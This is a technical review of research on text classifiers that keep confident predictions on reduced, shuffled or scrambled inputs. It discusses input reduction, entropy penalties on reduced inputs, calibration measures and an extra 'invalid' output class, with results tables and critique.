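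The method for choosing λ also matters. Shinoda and colleagues chose it from 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5 based on the model's score on ordinary SQuAD questions. This protects accuracy, but the score doesn't measure confidence on damaged inputs, so they could have selected a value that barely changes it.

No value of λ determines which difference the model will use to separate complete inputs from reduced ones. Shinoda and colleagues set out the hopeful argument. Let ŷ be the model's prediction on x, and let x_σ be the same input after a change σ, such as the deletion of the question. The importance of whatever σ removed is

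d(x, ŷ, σ) = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x_σ)

The difference f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x_σ) is the leave-one-out score applied to a larger piece of the input. Cross-entropy raises f(ŷ | x) when the prediction is correct, and the entropy term lowers f(ŷ | x_σ), so training should increase the difference. The researchers took a larger difference to mean that the removed words now had a causal effect on the prediction, and expected the model to generalise better to other datasets.

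The first half of the argument is sound, since the output now depends on whether the words are present. But the model could learn this dependence in two ways. It could learn to use "Broncos" to choose between San Jose State and Stanford, or it could keep finding the answer as before and separately learn to flatten its output when the question is very short or ungrammatical. Both give high confidence on the full question and high entropy on the reduced one, so both achieve the same low loss.

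## What happened when it was tried on reduced text?

A model can reach a low training loss by learning to use the words that reduction removes, or merely by flattening its output on short, broken text. To see what fine-tuning had changed, Feng and colleagues ran input reduction again on the fine-tuned models, counted the words that remained, and asked people to answer from them. Five years later, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi repeated the experiment on fact checking and added a measure of calibration and a check on which words remain.

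### Longer remnants at the same accuracy

| Task | Words left before | Words left after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, although the entropy term could easily have lowered it. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* reports that using the same term on scrambled sentences reduced this accuracy by more than 1% in some cases.

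The remnants got longer on all three tasks. They more than doubled in length on SQuAD, and gained 0.70 of a word on SNLI and 0.57 on VQA. The average SQuAD question has about eleven words, so even there the fine-tuned model usually kept its answer after more than half of the question was removed.

Some of the new remnants make much more sense. The question about Astor's money shrank to "did" before fine-tuning and to "spend Astor money on ?" afterwards. The remnant of "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" went from "Who the defeat the" to "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game". A third question, about what Tesla established after his Colorado experiments, went from "experiments ?" to "What Tesla establish experiments ?". Feng and colleagues selected these examples, so they don't show how common the improvement is.

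### What people made of the new remnants

Feng and colleagues also repeated both of their tests with crowd workers, using the new, longer remnants. In one test, workers answered from the remnants. In the other, they chose between each remnant and the same input cut at random to the same length. The table gives the new results and the change in points from the results for the original models' remnants.

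| Task | People's score | Change in score | Chose reduced over random (%) | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 51.61 | +19.89 | 62.75 | +9.05 |
| SNLI, entailment | 32.37 | +4.71 | 50.62 | +8.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 50.50 | −2.16 | 58.94 | +8.30 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 63.90 | +3.30 | 56.92 | +7.05 |
| VQA | 51.85 | +11.25 | 61.88 | +0.28 |

The gain was clearest on SQuAD. People scored 80.58 on the full questions, so with the reduced questions from the regularised model they regained about two fifths of the score they had lost to input reduction. On VQA they regained about a third.

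The SNLI results are much weaker. Feng and colleagues write that human accuracy rose on all three tasks, but for SNLI this is true only of the average over the three classes, which rose from 47.0% to 48.9%. Accuracy on neutral examples fell by about two points. People may have guessed "neutral" less often because the longer remnants gave them more reason to pick something else, which would lower the score on neutral pairs and raise it on the others. The drop may also be due to chance. If each percentage rests on about 200 answers, the standard error of a difference between two of them is about five points, as large as any of the three changes.

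A higher score doesn't prove that the model now keeps better words, because people can answer better from five words of a question than from two, whoever picks them. The preference test is meant to control for this by matching lengths. In that test, people came to favour the model's choice on SQuAD and on two SNLI classes. They were evenly split on entailment, and their preference barely changed on VQA, so the eleven-point rise in people's VQA scores could come from length alone.

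Even when the lengths match, people may be unable to tell well-chosen words from random ones if there are very few of them. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) describes an experiment in which people saw part of a film review and guessed which label a model had given it. With 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time when a trained selector chose the words and 63% of the time when the words were random. The selector's words were clearly better at greater lengths, and the benefit of adding more text levelled off at around 40%. The near-even split before fine-tuning could therefore be partly due to how short the remnants were, and the later preference could be partly due to the remnants being longer.

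A better control would stop the original model's deletions early and show people remnants of the same length as the fine-tuned model's. With five words left, the question about where the Broncos practised read "Where did practice the Super?" If that is typical, stopping early would not have produced anything like "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game", and fine-tuning must have changed which words the model treats as important. But these examples come from two different questions, and Feng and colleagues did not make the comparison systematically.

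### Does the search for remnants matter?

Running input reduction on every training example takes a lot of computation, so Feng and colleagues also tried a negative set that required less. They deleted words at random until each input was as short as its remnant from input reduction, then fine-tuned on the shortened inputs. This improved neither accuracy on ordinary examples nor the length of the remnants. They give no figures for this version and did not show its remnants to people.

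If the result is right, it rules out the explanation that the models improved simply because they had trained for longer. The result may also be evidence against the idea that fine-tuning on real remnants taught the model only to be unsure about any very short question. The random remnants were just as short, so they should have taught the same rule, and the model would then have stopped giving its old answer on short questions.

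That argument works only if the model was already confident on the random remnants. If its outputs on them were nearly flat, the entropy term had nothing to correct and would not have pushed the model to learn any rule. Input reduction avoids this problem because it deletes words only while the model's answer stays the same. Feng and colleagues do not report the model's confidence on the random remnants, so either explanation could be right.

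A similar comparison on BERT had a different outcome. In *MASKER*, Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) tried to stop text classifiers from relying on a few keywords. For example, a model trained to recognise reviews of Apple products might confidently classify "I ate an apple this morning" as one. They chose as keywords the words that received the most attention in the trained model, deleted each of the other words with a probability of 0.9, and trained the model towards a uniform output on what remained. Their penalty was KL(u‖p), the version that stays strong when the model is highly confident.

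The first test used product reviews, with a quarter of the categories for training and the rest as out-of-distribution inputs. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen review from the training categories gets a higher confidence than one from the other categories, so guessing would score 50%. The penalty raised AUROC from 80.56% to 82.60%, with no loss of accuracy on the training categories. Randomly chosen keywords gave 81.51%, about half of the gain. In a second test, sentiment classifiers were trained on one of three sets of reviews and tested on the other two. Average accuracy over the six combinations was 81.3% without the penalty, 84.7% with keywords picked by attention and 85.7% with random ones.

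Random deletion was therefore useful to Moon and colleagues, although it had done nothing for Feng and colleagues. The two teams measured different things. A model has to be trained on the kind of fragment that input reduction finds to hold up when someone runs input reduction again. Its performance on unfamiliar reviews seems to depend much less on which fragments it was trained on.

### What the first experiment did not measure

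Feng and colleagues argued that over-confidence causes the problem, but they did not measure calibration before or after fine-tuning. The entropy term acts on the model's confidence on reduced inputs, but they did not report average confidence or entropy on those inputs after fine-tuning, and gave confidences for only three examples.

| Task | Full input, original model | Remnant, original model | New remnant, fine-tuned model |
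|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.78 | 0.91 ("did") | 0.52 ("spend Astor money on ?") |
| SNLI | 0.977 | 0.706 ("dancing") | 0.717 ("two man dancing") |
| VQA | 0.847 | 0.918 ("flower?") | 0.745 ("What color is flower?") |

The last two columns compare different texts, so they do not show how confident the fine-tuned model would be on "did". On SNLI the confidence did not fall. The VQA remnant is the full question without the word "the", and the fine-tuned model's confidence on it is about ten points lower than the original model's on the full question. This could mean the model has become less sure of valid questions too, but it is a single example, and another figure in the same paper gives 0.827 and 0.819 for the first two VQA values.

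The experiments also lack a comparison with the ordinary confidence penalty, which rewards entropy on complete inputs. Without that comparison, one can't tell whether the models improved because of the reduced inputs or the extra entropy.

### The test on fact checking

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi filled both gaps. Their models decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. One of their three datasets, FEVER, has a third label for claims that the evidence does not settle. VITAMINC starts from FEVER and edits the evidence so that the correct label flips. COVIDFACT has only 3,263 training examples, compared with 178,059 in FEVER and 121,700 in VITAMINC.

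All the models use RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model from 2019. The researchers compared plain training, temperature scaling, three penalties on ordinary inputs, and the same three on reduced inputs. They shortened only the claim. They counted tokens instead of words and removed them one at a time without a beam search, so their lengths are not comparable with those of Feng and colleagues. Each cell below gives ECE (%), the average number of tokens left in the claim, and accuracy (%).

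| Training | COVIDFACT | FEVER | VITAMINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.2 / 5.8 / 82.7 | 2.4 / 4.1 / 96.2 | 4.0 / 2.4 / 94.2 |
| Plain, then temperature scaling | 14.0 / – / 82.7 | 2.0 / – / 96.2 | 3.5 / – / 94.2 |
| Label smoothing, ordinary inputs | 9.8 / 5.2 / 84.7 | 1.8 / 3.7 / 96.2 | 1.9 / 2.4 / 94.1 |
| Confidence penalty, ordinary inputs | 7.3 / 4.7 / 82.9 | 1.5 / 3.7 / 96.2 | 2.6 / 2.3 / 94.0 |
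| Jeffreys, ordinary inputs | 6.6 / 5.2 / 84.2 | 2.0 / 3.5 / 96.2 | 1.7 / 2.3 / 94.0 |
| Cross-entropy to uniform, reduced inputs | 7.4 / 6.1 / 82.2 | 1.9 / 6.5 / 96.3 | 4.2 / 3.9 / 94.0 |
| Entropy term, reduced inputs | 13.5 / 6.2 / 82.2 | 2.1 / 6.8 / 96.0 | 4.1 / 4.2 / 94.2 |
| Jeffreys, reduced inputs | 10.6 / 7.2 / 83.7 | 2.1 / 7.0 / 96.2 | 4.1 / 4.3 / 94.0 |

The main results of the first experiment also hold on a pretrained model. Accuracy stays within 0.3 points on the two large datasets. It varies more on COVIDFACT, but that test set has only 404 claims, so each accuracy has a standard error of nearly two points. The penalties on reduced inputs produced the longest remnants on every dataset. Remnants were 59% to 79% longer than with plain training on FEVER and VITAMINC, but only 5% to 24% longer on COVIDFACT, perhaps because there were few training claims to reduce.

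Applying the same penalties to ordinary inputs, a comparison missing from the first experiment, made the remnants slightly shorter in eight of the nine cases and left their length unchanged in the ninth. Raising entropy in general therefore does not help against input reduction, and the improvement depends on applying the penalties to reduced inputs.

### Short remnants without over-confidence

These results also suggest that poor calibration doesn't explain the problem, because the plainly trained models were already well calibrated on FEVER and VITAMINC. Most of their predictions had a confidence above 0.95, and among those they were right slightly more often than their confidence implied. Even so, the claims shrank to 4.1 and 2.4 tokens. One model was 99.8% confident that the evidence supported "Aristotle tutored Alexander the Great", and still 99.1% confident when only "otle tut" was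 left.

On COVIDFACT, the plain model was badly over-confident, and the confidence penalty cut its ECE from 15.2% to 7.3%. If general over-confidence were responsible for the short remnants, they should have grown longer, but they shrank from 5.8 tokens to 4.7.

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi conclude that over-confidence is not the only cause. This is right if over-confidence means what ECE measures on ordinary claims. But 99.1% confidence on "otle tut" is more than a reader could justify from that text, however well the model is calibrated elsewhere. Like the earlier results on BERT and XLNet, the experiment refutes one version of the over-confidence explanation, but not the version given by Feng and colleagues, who blame the training objective. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi favour an additional explanation, that some remnants contain patterns which really do predict the label.

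Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, also found that good calibration does not prove that a model reasons soundly. They fine-tuned five pretrained models on eight classification tasks. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if one of the three words that most influenced it was also among the 5% of words most closely tied to the predicted label in the data. They report that better-calibrated models tended to use more shortcuts. On a test of grammatical acceptability, for example, BERT had the lowest ECE of the five models, 0.11, and the highest share of shortcut predictions, 66.73%.

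But the pattern did not hold on a task that sorts questions by type, where BERT again had the most shortcut predictions (97.40%) but by far the worst ECE (0.39). The definition of a shortcut is also broad enough to include the word "awesome" as a sign of a positive review. The results do support the weaker claim that a model with a low ECE may still rely heavily on single words.

### What it costs in calibration

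Kruengkrai and Yamagishi conclude that the remedy improves interpretability but worsens calibration. Whether calibration gets worse depends on the comparison. On COVIDFACT, rewarding entropy on reduced inputs gave an ECE of 13.5%, much worse than the 7.3% from rewarding entropy on ordinary inputs but better than the 15.2% from plain training. On FEVER, the ECE was 2.1% with reduced inputs, 1.5% with ordinary inputs and 2.4% with plain training. The remedy did worse than plain training only on VITAMINC, by 0.1 points.

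Adding the entropy term on reduced inputs to plain training therefore does almost no harm to calibration, but using it in place of an ordinary confidence penalty gives up most of the improvement that penalty would have brought. The training objective would lead one to expect this. When the penalty applies only to reduced inputs, nothing restrains the model's confidence on complete claims, and the usual loss keeps pushing that confidence towards 1.

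With one exception, the penalties on reduced inputs gave higher calibration error than their ordinary counterparts. On COVIDFACT, using cross-entropy to train towards a uniform output on reduced inputs gave an ECE of 7.4%, while label smoothing, its counterpart on ordinary inputs, gave 9.8%. The ranking of the three reduced-input penalties on this dataset is weak evidence of which form works best. The researchers chose a weight of 0.05 for the entropy term and 0.5 for the other two, so the penalties differ in strength as well as form, and an ECE calculated from 404 claims in 20 bins is a rough estimate.

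Adding temperature scaling after training, with T = 1.2, lowered the ECE of the model trained with the entropy term from 13.5% to 12.4%, about as small an improvement as it made to the plain model. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi did not test a penalty on ordinary and reduced inputs together, which might combine the lower ECE from penalising ordinary inputs with the longer remnants from penalising reduced ones.

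### What length can and cannot measure

In both experiments, success is measured largely by the length of the reduced input. Longer reduced inputs are supposed to make more sense to people, though Kruengkrai and Yamagishi call length only a proxy for a quick assessment. The measure's main weakness is that input reduction stops when the predicted label changes, regardless of the model's confidence.

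For two labels one can show that length does not depend on calibration at all. Let d be the gap between the logits of the predicted label and the other one. At temperature T, the loss for the predicted label is

ℓ = log(1 + exp(−d / T))

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi rank each token by the size of the gradient of this loss with respect to the token's embedding e:

‖∂ℓ/∂e‖ = ‖∂d/∂e‖ / (T · (1 + exp(d / T)))

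The denominator is the same for every token in the claim, so changing T does not change which token has the smallest gradient. It also doesn't change the sign of d, so the label flips at the same point. A logit gap of 4.6 gives a confidence of 0.99 at T = 1 and 0.61 at T = 10, but the procedure deletes the same tokens in the same order and ends with the same remnant. This helps explain why penalties that make a model less confident in general need not make its remnants longer.

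Remnants can also get longer without the model having come to depend on the right words. If a model's output is nearly uniform, deleting any word can change the predicted label and end the procedure early. SQuAD is especially prone to this because the model must choose exactly the same stretch of text at every step, and a paragraph offers many competing stretches. This might be one reason why the remnants grew most on SQuAD.

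An average length can also hide large differences between labels. On the COVIDFACT development set, supported claims shrank from 19.7 tokens to 11.9, while refuted claims shrank from 20.5 to 3.1. The overall average of about 6 is not typical of either group, and a change in only one group could raise it. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi suggest that supported claims need to stay longer. The FEVER results only partly fit this, because supported and refuted claims both ended at 4.9 tokens, and only the claims that the evidence did not settle were shorter, at 1.9.

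Finally, small differences in reduced-input length between two models may mean very little. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) studied related tests that hide the most important words step by step and record how the prediction changes, and found that otherwise comparable classifiers got widely different scores. The partly hidden texts also lay outside the training distribution, so the models behaved unpredictably on them. Reduced inputs are similarly unusual, so a difference such as 4.1 tokens against 3.7 on FEVER should not count for much without repeated training runs.

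### Do the longer remnants keep the right word?

The ideal check would be to ask people, as Feng and colleagues did, but Kruengkrai and Yamagishi considered this too slow and costly. Instead, they relied on the fact that each false claim in COVIDFACT is a true claim with one salient word replaced by something that reverses the meaning. For example, one true claim mentions "long-term persistence" of antibodies in healthcare workers, and its false version mentions "pre-term persistence". Both claims have the same evidence, so only the replaced word can justify different labels.

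The model trained with the ordinary confidence penalty still labelled the false version correctly when only "term ars" was left. For the model trained with the entropy term on reduced inputs, the reduction stopped at "Pre - term persistence infected", which still contains the decisive word. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi counted how often this happened among the claims each model classified correctly.

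As a rough baseline, the last column in the table below gives the share of salient words that would remain if words were deleted at random. This is the average remaining length divided by the average length of a full claim (about 20.2 tokens).

| Training | Tokens left | Salient word kept (%) | Expected from blind deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.8 | 49.5 | 29 |
| Label smoothing, ordinary inputs | 5.2 | 40.8 | 26 |
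| Confidence penalty, ordinary inputs | 4.7 | 38.0 | 23 |
| Jeffreys, ordinary inputs | 5.2 | 44.2 | 26 |
| Cross-entropy to uniform, reduced inputs | 6.1 | 44.7 | 30 |
| Entropy term, reduced inputs | 6.2 | 60.1 | 31 |
| Jeffreys, reduced inputs | 7.2 | 36.5 | 36 |

The original remedy, the entropy term, does best. With it, 60.1% of remnants kept the salient word, compared with 49.5% for plain training, and the remnants were only 0.4 tokens longer. The extra length is too small to explain the increase, so this is the best evidence that fine-tuning on reduced inputs can make a model depend more on a word that matters.

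Of the seven models, the Jeffreys variant on reduced inputs had the longest remnants but kept the smallest share of salient words, 36.5%, which is about what random deletion would leave. Judged by length alone, it would have looked like the best model. Across all seven, the correlation between remnant length and the share of salient words kept is only 0.12.

It is unclear why two such similar penalties differ so much. The Jeffreys variant had ten times the weight, and its push does not fade at high confidence. It may have flattened the model's outputs so much that small deletions flipped the label, which would lengthen the remnants without making the model rank the salient word any higher. A test with equal weights could settle this. The differences are too large to be explained by the limited number of claims, since each percentage has a standard error of about 2.7 points, but results might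 also vary between training runs of the same model.

The check also has weaknesses, including how the dataset's salient words were chosen. For *COVID-Fact*, Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2021) chose them using the attention scores of a BERT model they had trained to judge scientific claims. To test this method, they asked crowd workers to pick, in 150 claims, a word whose replacement could invert the meaning. The method's top three candidates included 68% of the workers' choices. Some replacements are also odd. In one claim about a vaccine, "rare allergic reactions" became "systemic allergic reactions", which does not invert the meaning.

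This matters less than it might seem, because the replaced word is the only difference between the two claims, whether or not a person would have picked it. A more serious worry is that RoBERTa is closely related to BERT and may favour the same words for the same reasons, which would raise all seven models' scores. The check also tests only whether the word is present, so a remnant such as "Pre - term persistence infected" passes even though a reader would struggle to work out the claim.

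Kruengkrai and Yamagishi list further limits. They tested only fact checking, and expect their findings to carry over mainly to tasks of a similar form, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They did not use beam search, so they could not collect several reduced inputs of the same length for one claim. They also left out many newer regularisation methods.

### Where later work took the idea

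*Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (2023) reused input reduction from the original experiment on a recurrent network that turns school arithmetic problems into equations. For the problems the network could solve, a median of 68.1% of the words had been removed by the time its answer became wrong. One problem lost 22 words and became "his number0 each his number1 many", and the network still produced the right equation with 99% confidence. The fault therefore also occurs in a model that writes out an equation instead of choosing a label, but the experiment did not test the remedy.

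*What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) also uses the entropy term, but to train a second model that learns to highlight the words that explain a classifier's decision. Part of the second model's training loss is lower when the classifier's output on the unhighlighted words is closer to uniform, on the reasoning that text without its relevant words should not yield a meaningful classification. This does not make the classifier itself less confident on fragments.

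## Does it work on shuffled and otherwise scrambled sentences?

Unlike scrambling, input reduction keeps the model's prediction by construction. Sorting a sentence's words alphabetically, for example, is not designed to preserve the model's answer, but the model may still give the same one. Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens, then compared the entropy term with two other remedies.

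### Nine ways to ruin a sentence

They used five datasets. SNLI and MNLI share the same entailment task, but MNLI covers a wider range of writing and speech. The task in QQP and MRPC is to decide whether two texts are paraphrases, and in SST-2 it is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. When the input was a pair of texts, they changed only one text. The table describes the changes for an entailment pair and gives the results for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on MNLI.

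| Transformation | What it does to the hypothesis | Judged meaningless by people (%) | Prediction kept (%) | Average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | Puts the words in alphabetical order | 94.07 | 79.1 | 94.86 |
| Reverse | Reverses the word order | 95.59 | 76.9 | 94.15 |
| Shuffle | Reorders at random until no two neighbours stay together | 94.20 | 79.4 | 94.94 |
| CopySort | Swaps in the premise's words, sorted | 95.42 | 90.5 | 97.96 |
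| Drop | Deletes the less important half of the words | 85.79 | 69.4 | 94.01 |
| Repeat | Overwrites that half with one of the most important words | 100.00 | 49.7 | 90.46 |
| Replace | Overwrites that half with random words | 91.21 | 63.0 | 94.81 |
| CopyOne | Swaps in the premise's most important word alone | 100.00 | 80.4 | 94.94 |
| PBSMT | Swaps in the output of a crude translation program | 79.92 | 57.0 | 95.05 |

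CopySort and CopyOne replace the hypothesis completely, so predictions can't be judged against the original label. For these two, the fourth column gives the share of pairs that RoBERTa labelled as entailment. Entailment models tend to choose this label when the two texts share words. Drop, Repeat, Replace and CopyOne use importance scores computed with the same gradient estimate as input reduction.

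The third column comes from a check on whether the transformations destroy meaning. Three crowd workers judged each of 900 transformed and 900 untouched sentences by majority vote. They called only 7.83% of the untouched sentences meaningless. PBSMT, the least destructive transformation, uses a phrase-based translation system trained on the premises and hypotheses of a single label. Some of its output is almost a sentence, such as "The relationship of this is not a thing in the beginning".

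RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same 79% of the time after the words were sorted alphabetically, compared with about a third of the time for a model that ignored the scrambled text. RoBERTa's average confidence was 95% on the sorted text and 98% on intact pairs. In one example, sorting turned the hypothesis "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" into "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the", and RoBERTa's confidence in entailment fell from 0.99 to 0.97.

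The other tasks gave similar results, and in some cases the model's confidence was harder to justify. The review "old-form moviemaking at its best" became "CBS scare 1966 moviem GS at; 200b; NZ add". The new text lacked the word "best", but the model was still 99.98% confident that the review was positive.

Larger models and different designs did not help much. Across eleven models tested on MNLI, the average share of predictions that stayed the same after scrambling ranged from about 67% for BERT-base to 76% for a recurrent network, even though recurrent networks read words in order. RoBERTa-large did slightly worse than RoBERTa-base.

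### Calibration improves, the answers stay

Gupta and colleagues next tried label smoothing, temperature scaling and focal loss, three standard ways to calibrate a classifier. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss on an example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct label, so examples that the model already gets right count for less. They used γ = 2, which reduces the loss at p = 0.9 to a hundredth of its usual value.

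| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Kept after reordering (%) | Kept after gradient-based changes (%) | Kept after PBSMT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.31 | 0.11 | 82.35 | 60.65 | 57.02 |
| Label smoothing | 86.89 | 0.06 | 81.85 | 59.51 | 56.30 |
| Focal loss | 86.98 | 0.05 | 80.39 | 60.32 | 56.49 |
| Temperature scaling | 87.31 | 0.09 | 81.49 | 59.18 | 57.04 |

Label smoothing and focal loss roughly halved the calibration error on intact sentences, but they only slightly reduced how often the models kept their answers when the sentences were scrambled.

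Temperature scaling never changes a prediction, so the share of predictions kept in its row should be exactly the same as with no calibration. The differences of up to 1.5 points must come from something else, such as a fresh set of shuffles.

Temperature scaling changes confidence, but Gupta and colleagues do not report confidence for the calibrated models. At their fitted temperature of T = 3.21, if the other two labels split the remaining probability equally, confidence would fall from 0.98 to 0.68 on an intact pair and from 0.95 to 0.61 on a scrambled one.

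### The entropy term against its rivals

After Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned with the entropy term, the share of predictions that stayed the same on scrambled inputs fell to an average of 35%, close to chance for three labels. Average confidence also fell markedly.

They treated an input as invalid if the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Using held-out data, they chose the threshold that caught the most scrambled inputs without lowering accuracy on intact sentences by more than three points. They compared this combination with a threshold on the untreated model after temperature scaling, and with a model trained to use an extra label, "invalid". Each cell below gives accuracy on intact inputs and the share of scrambled inputs caught, both in per cent.

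| Dataset | Untreated accuracy | Threshold alone | Entropy term and threshold | Extra "invalid" class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.31 | 83.40 / 57.95 | 86.11 / 89.22 | 85.44 / 97.10 |
| SNLI | 90.87 | 88.01 / 54.68 | 89.65 / 93.54 | 90.88 / 98.41 |
| QQP | 90.70 | 90.25 / 29.20 | 90.29 / 88.72 | 90.08 / 95.24 |
| MRPC | 89.46 | 89.46 / 36.82 | 88.24 / 99.43 | 88.73 / 99.78 |
| SST-2 | 94.04 | 90.37 / 35.79 | 92.66 / 95.41 | 92.78 / 96.35 |

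A confidence threshold works badly on the untreated model because the model's confidence on intact and scrambled text overlaps heavily. On MNLI, the threshold catches only 58% of scrambled inputs and lowers accuracy by almost four points because it also rejects valid pairs. The entropy term separates the confidence scores of the two groups, which raises the share caught to 89% and reduces the accuracy loss to 1.2 points.

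The extra class detects more scrambled inputs than the entropy term on all five datasets. On MNLI it misses 2.9% of them, compared with 10.8% for the entropy term, but loses another 0.67 points of accuracy. Gupta and colleagues judge it the best balance of the three remedies. That is fair for SNLI, MRPC and SST-2, where it is also the more accurate of the two trained remedies. On MNLI and QQP the choice depends on how serious it is to miss a scrambled input.

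However, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the extra class, because the entropy term had a weight of 0.1 while the "invalid" label entered the ordinary loss at full weight. The untreated model is also nearly certain on many scrambled sentences, where the entropy term's gradient is weak. A fairer baseline would be training towards the uniform distribution with cross-entropy at full weight.

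### What the extra class can express

An entailment classifier outputs three probabilities, and the entropy term trains it to make each about 0.33 when the hypothesis is scrambled. Some well-formed pairs should also get a spread-out answer. If the premise is "A woman sits in a café with a cup" and the hypothesis is "The woman is having a drink", careful readers could split between entailment and neutral. A sensible output would be 0.48 for each of those labels and 0.04 for contradiction. A system that rejects every input whose highest probability is below 0.5 would reject this pair along with the scrambled ones.

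With two labels, a model might assign probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) to a review that is half praise and half complaint, and it should assign the same to a scrambled review. Entropy, or any other function of those two probabilities, would then be the same for both reviews.

Adding a fourth output, the probability that the input is invalid, removes the conflict. The model can then assign (0.47, 0.47, 0.04, 0.02) to the café pair and (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97) to the scrambled pair. Dividing the first three numbers by their sum gives the label probabilities assuming the input is valid, which for the café pair are again about (0.48, 0.48, 0.04).

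Gupta and colleagues had no separate set of ambiguous but valid inputs, so their results do not show how large this advantage is. However, nothing trains a model with the extra class to divide the remaining probability evenly, so it may still give an ordinary label with high confidence when it fails to recognise a scrambled input.

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) developed the extra class further in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*. They cut each text into single words, pairs or runs of three, shuffled the pieces, and added one invalid example for every valid one, whereas Gupta and colleagues had used 4.5. On MNLI, a BERT model trained this way flagged 94.5% to 99.5% of the shuffled inputs as invalid and wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the intact ones.

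Al-Negheimish and colleagues also looked for signs that the model had learnt to use word order rather than just to spot scrambled text. They used HANS, a set of grammatical entailment pairs built to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The judge near the lawyer resigned" contains the phrase "the lawyer resigned" but does not entail it. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 0.58% to 38.14% for this type, and from 2.66% to 11.48% for a harder type in which the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise. Since these sentences are all well formed, detecting scrambled text could not have produced the gains, so some of the training carried over to ordinary reading. But the model still accepted most of the false inferences, and both scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing.

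Another of their results suggests that pretrained BERT had captured more about word order than its entailment labels showed. When they fine-tuned it to judge whether sentences are grammatical, without any invalid class, it accepted only 185 of 967 sentences shuffled in runs of three, and 114 of 967 shuffled in pairs. Entailment training does little to make a model use this information, because the training examples are all in normal order.

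### A hundred shuffles per example

Sinha and colleagues tested the entropy term on permuted sentences alone. They shuffled both premise and hypothesis so that no word kept its place, and made 100 versions of every example. Their main measure, Ω_max, is the share of examples for which at least one of these versions gets the correct label:

Ω_max = (number of examples with at least one permutation labelled correctly) / (number of examples)

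RoBERTa-large reached an Ω_max of 0.987 on MNLI, meaning that for 98.7% of pairs it labelled at least one of 100 scrambled versions correctly. This is higher than its accuracy of 0.906 on intact pairs, but a model that picked one of the three labels at random would score practically 1, since its probability of missing on all 100 versions is (2/3)¹⁰⁰. Stronger evidence comes from the pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly in normal order. On average, it gave the correct label to 70.7% of their permutations, usually with low entropy. Word order still had some effect on its predictions, since a model that only used which words were present would have scored 100%.

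They then fine-tuned RoBERTa with one permuted copy of each training example and the entropy term at full weight. On MNLI, Ω_max fell from 0.984 to 0.328, while accuracy on intact pairs rose from 0.905 to 0.908. Gupta and colleagues lost more than a point of accuracy on the same dataset, but they used a smaller model, many more invalid examples, and a threshold that may reject valid pairs.

Ω_max ended between 0.328 and 0.334 on all seven evaluation sets, probably because the new model gives every permuted pair the same label. This is an inference, because Sinha and colleagues do not report which labels the model chose. If its output on any permuted pair is almost flat, say (0.335, 0.333, 0.332), with the same label always slightly ahead, it gives that label to all 100 permutations of every example. It is then always right on examples with that label and always wrong on the rest. The three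 labels are about equally common, so Ω_max is about one third. If the slight lead had moved between labels from one permutation to the next, at least one of the 100 predictions would almost always have been correct, and Ω_max would have stayed close to 1 even though the entropy was just as high.

A score of zero on permuted sentences is the wrong goal for a model that must always choose a label, because the model could avoid the correct label every time only by identifying it. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless infer from the lack of scores near zero that other methods could do better. A score of one third doesn't prove that the model is uncertain, because a model that answered "neutral" to every permuted pair with complete confidence would get the same score. However, the training objective makes a flat output much more likely, and Gupta and colleagues did observe lower confidence after similar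 training.

### Do scrambled sentences have no right answer?

Both experiments assume that scrambling leaves nothing to be confident about. The two sets of authors tested people to support this, with mixed results.

Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers to label 450 transformed MNLI examples by "reconstructing the inputs to the best of their abilities". The workers got 35% right, compared with 77% on intact examples. On SST-2 they got 49% right on transformed examples and 83% on intact ones. The scores on transformed examples are at chance level, but they pool all nine transformations, several of which delete or overwrite half the words, so they do not show that changing the word order alone is enough to stop people from recovering the label.

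Sinha and colleagues gave 200 permuted pairs to two experts on entailment, one of them a linguist. One expert labelled 58.1% of the pairs correctly, far above chance, and the other 37.8%.

The experts did much worse than RoBERTa, but the researchers had chosen only permutations that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so its score had to be 100%. Its average over all permutations is a fairer comparison: 70.7% for pairs it had labelled correctly in normal order, and 38.3% for pairs it had got wrong in normal order but right in at least one permutation. The better expert scored 64.9% and 51.5% on pairs from those two groups. The permutations that RoBERTa labels correctly may also be easier for people, and the margins of error are about ten points, but the results don't support the idea that RoBERTa uses information in the shuffled words that no person could.

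Sinha and colleagues' examples suggest the same. The shuffled sentence "bars restaurants are There and to close boats" is easy to put back in order. In another pair, the premise says that some people were not operating at the level of metaphor and the hypothesis says that they were. After shuffling, still only one of the two contains "n't", which is enough for a good guess at "contradiction".

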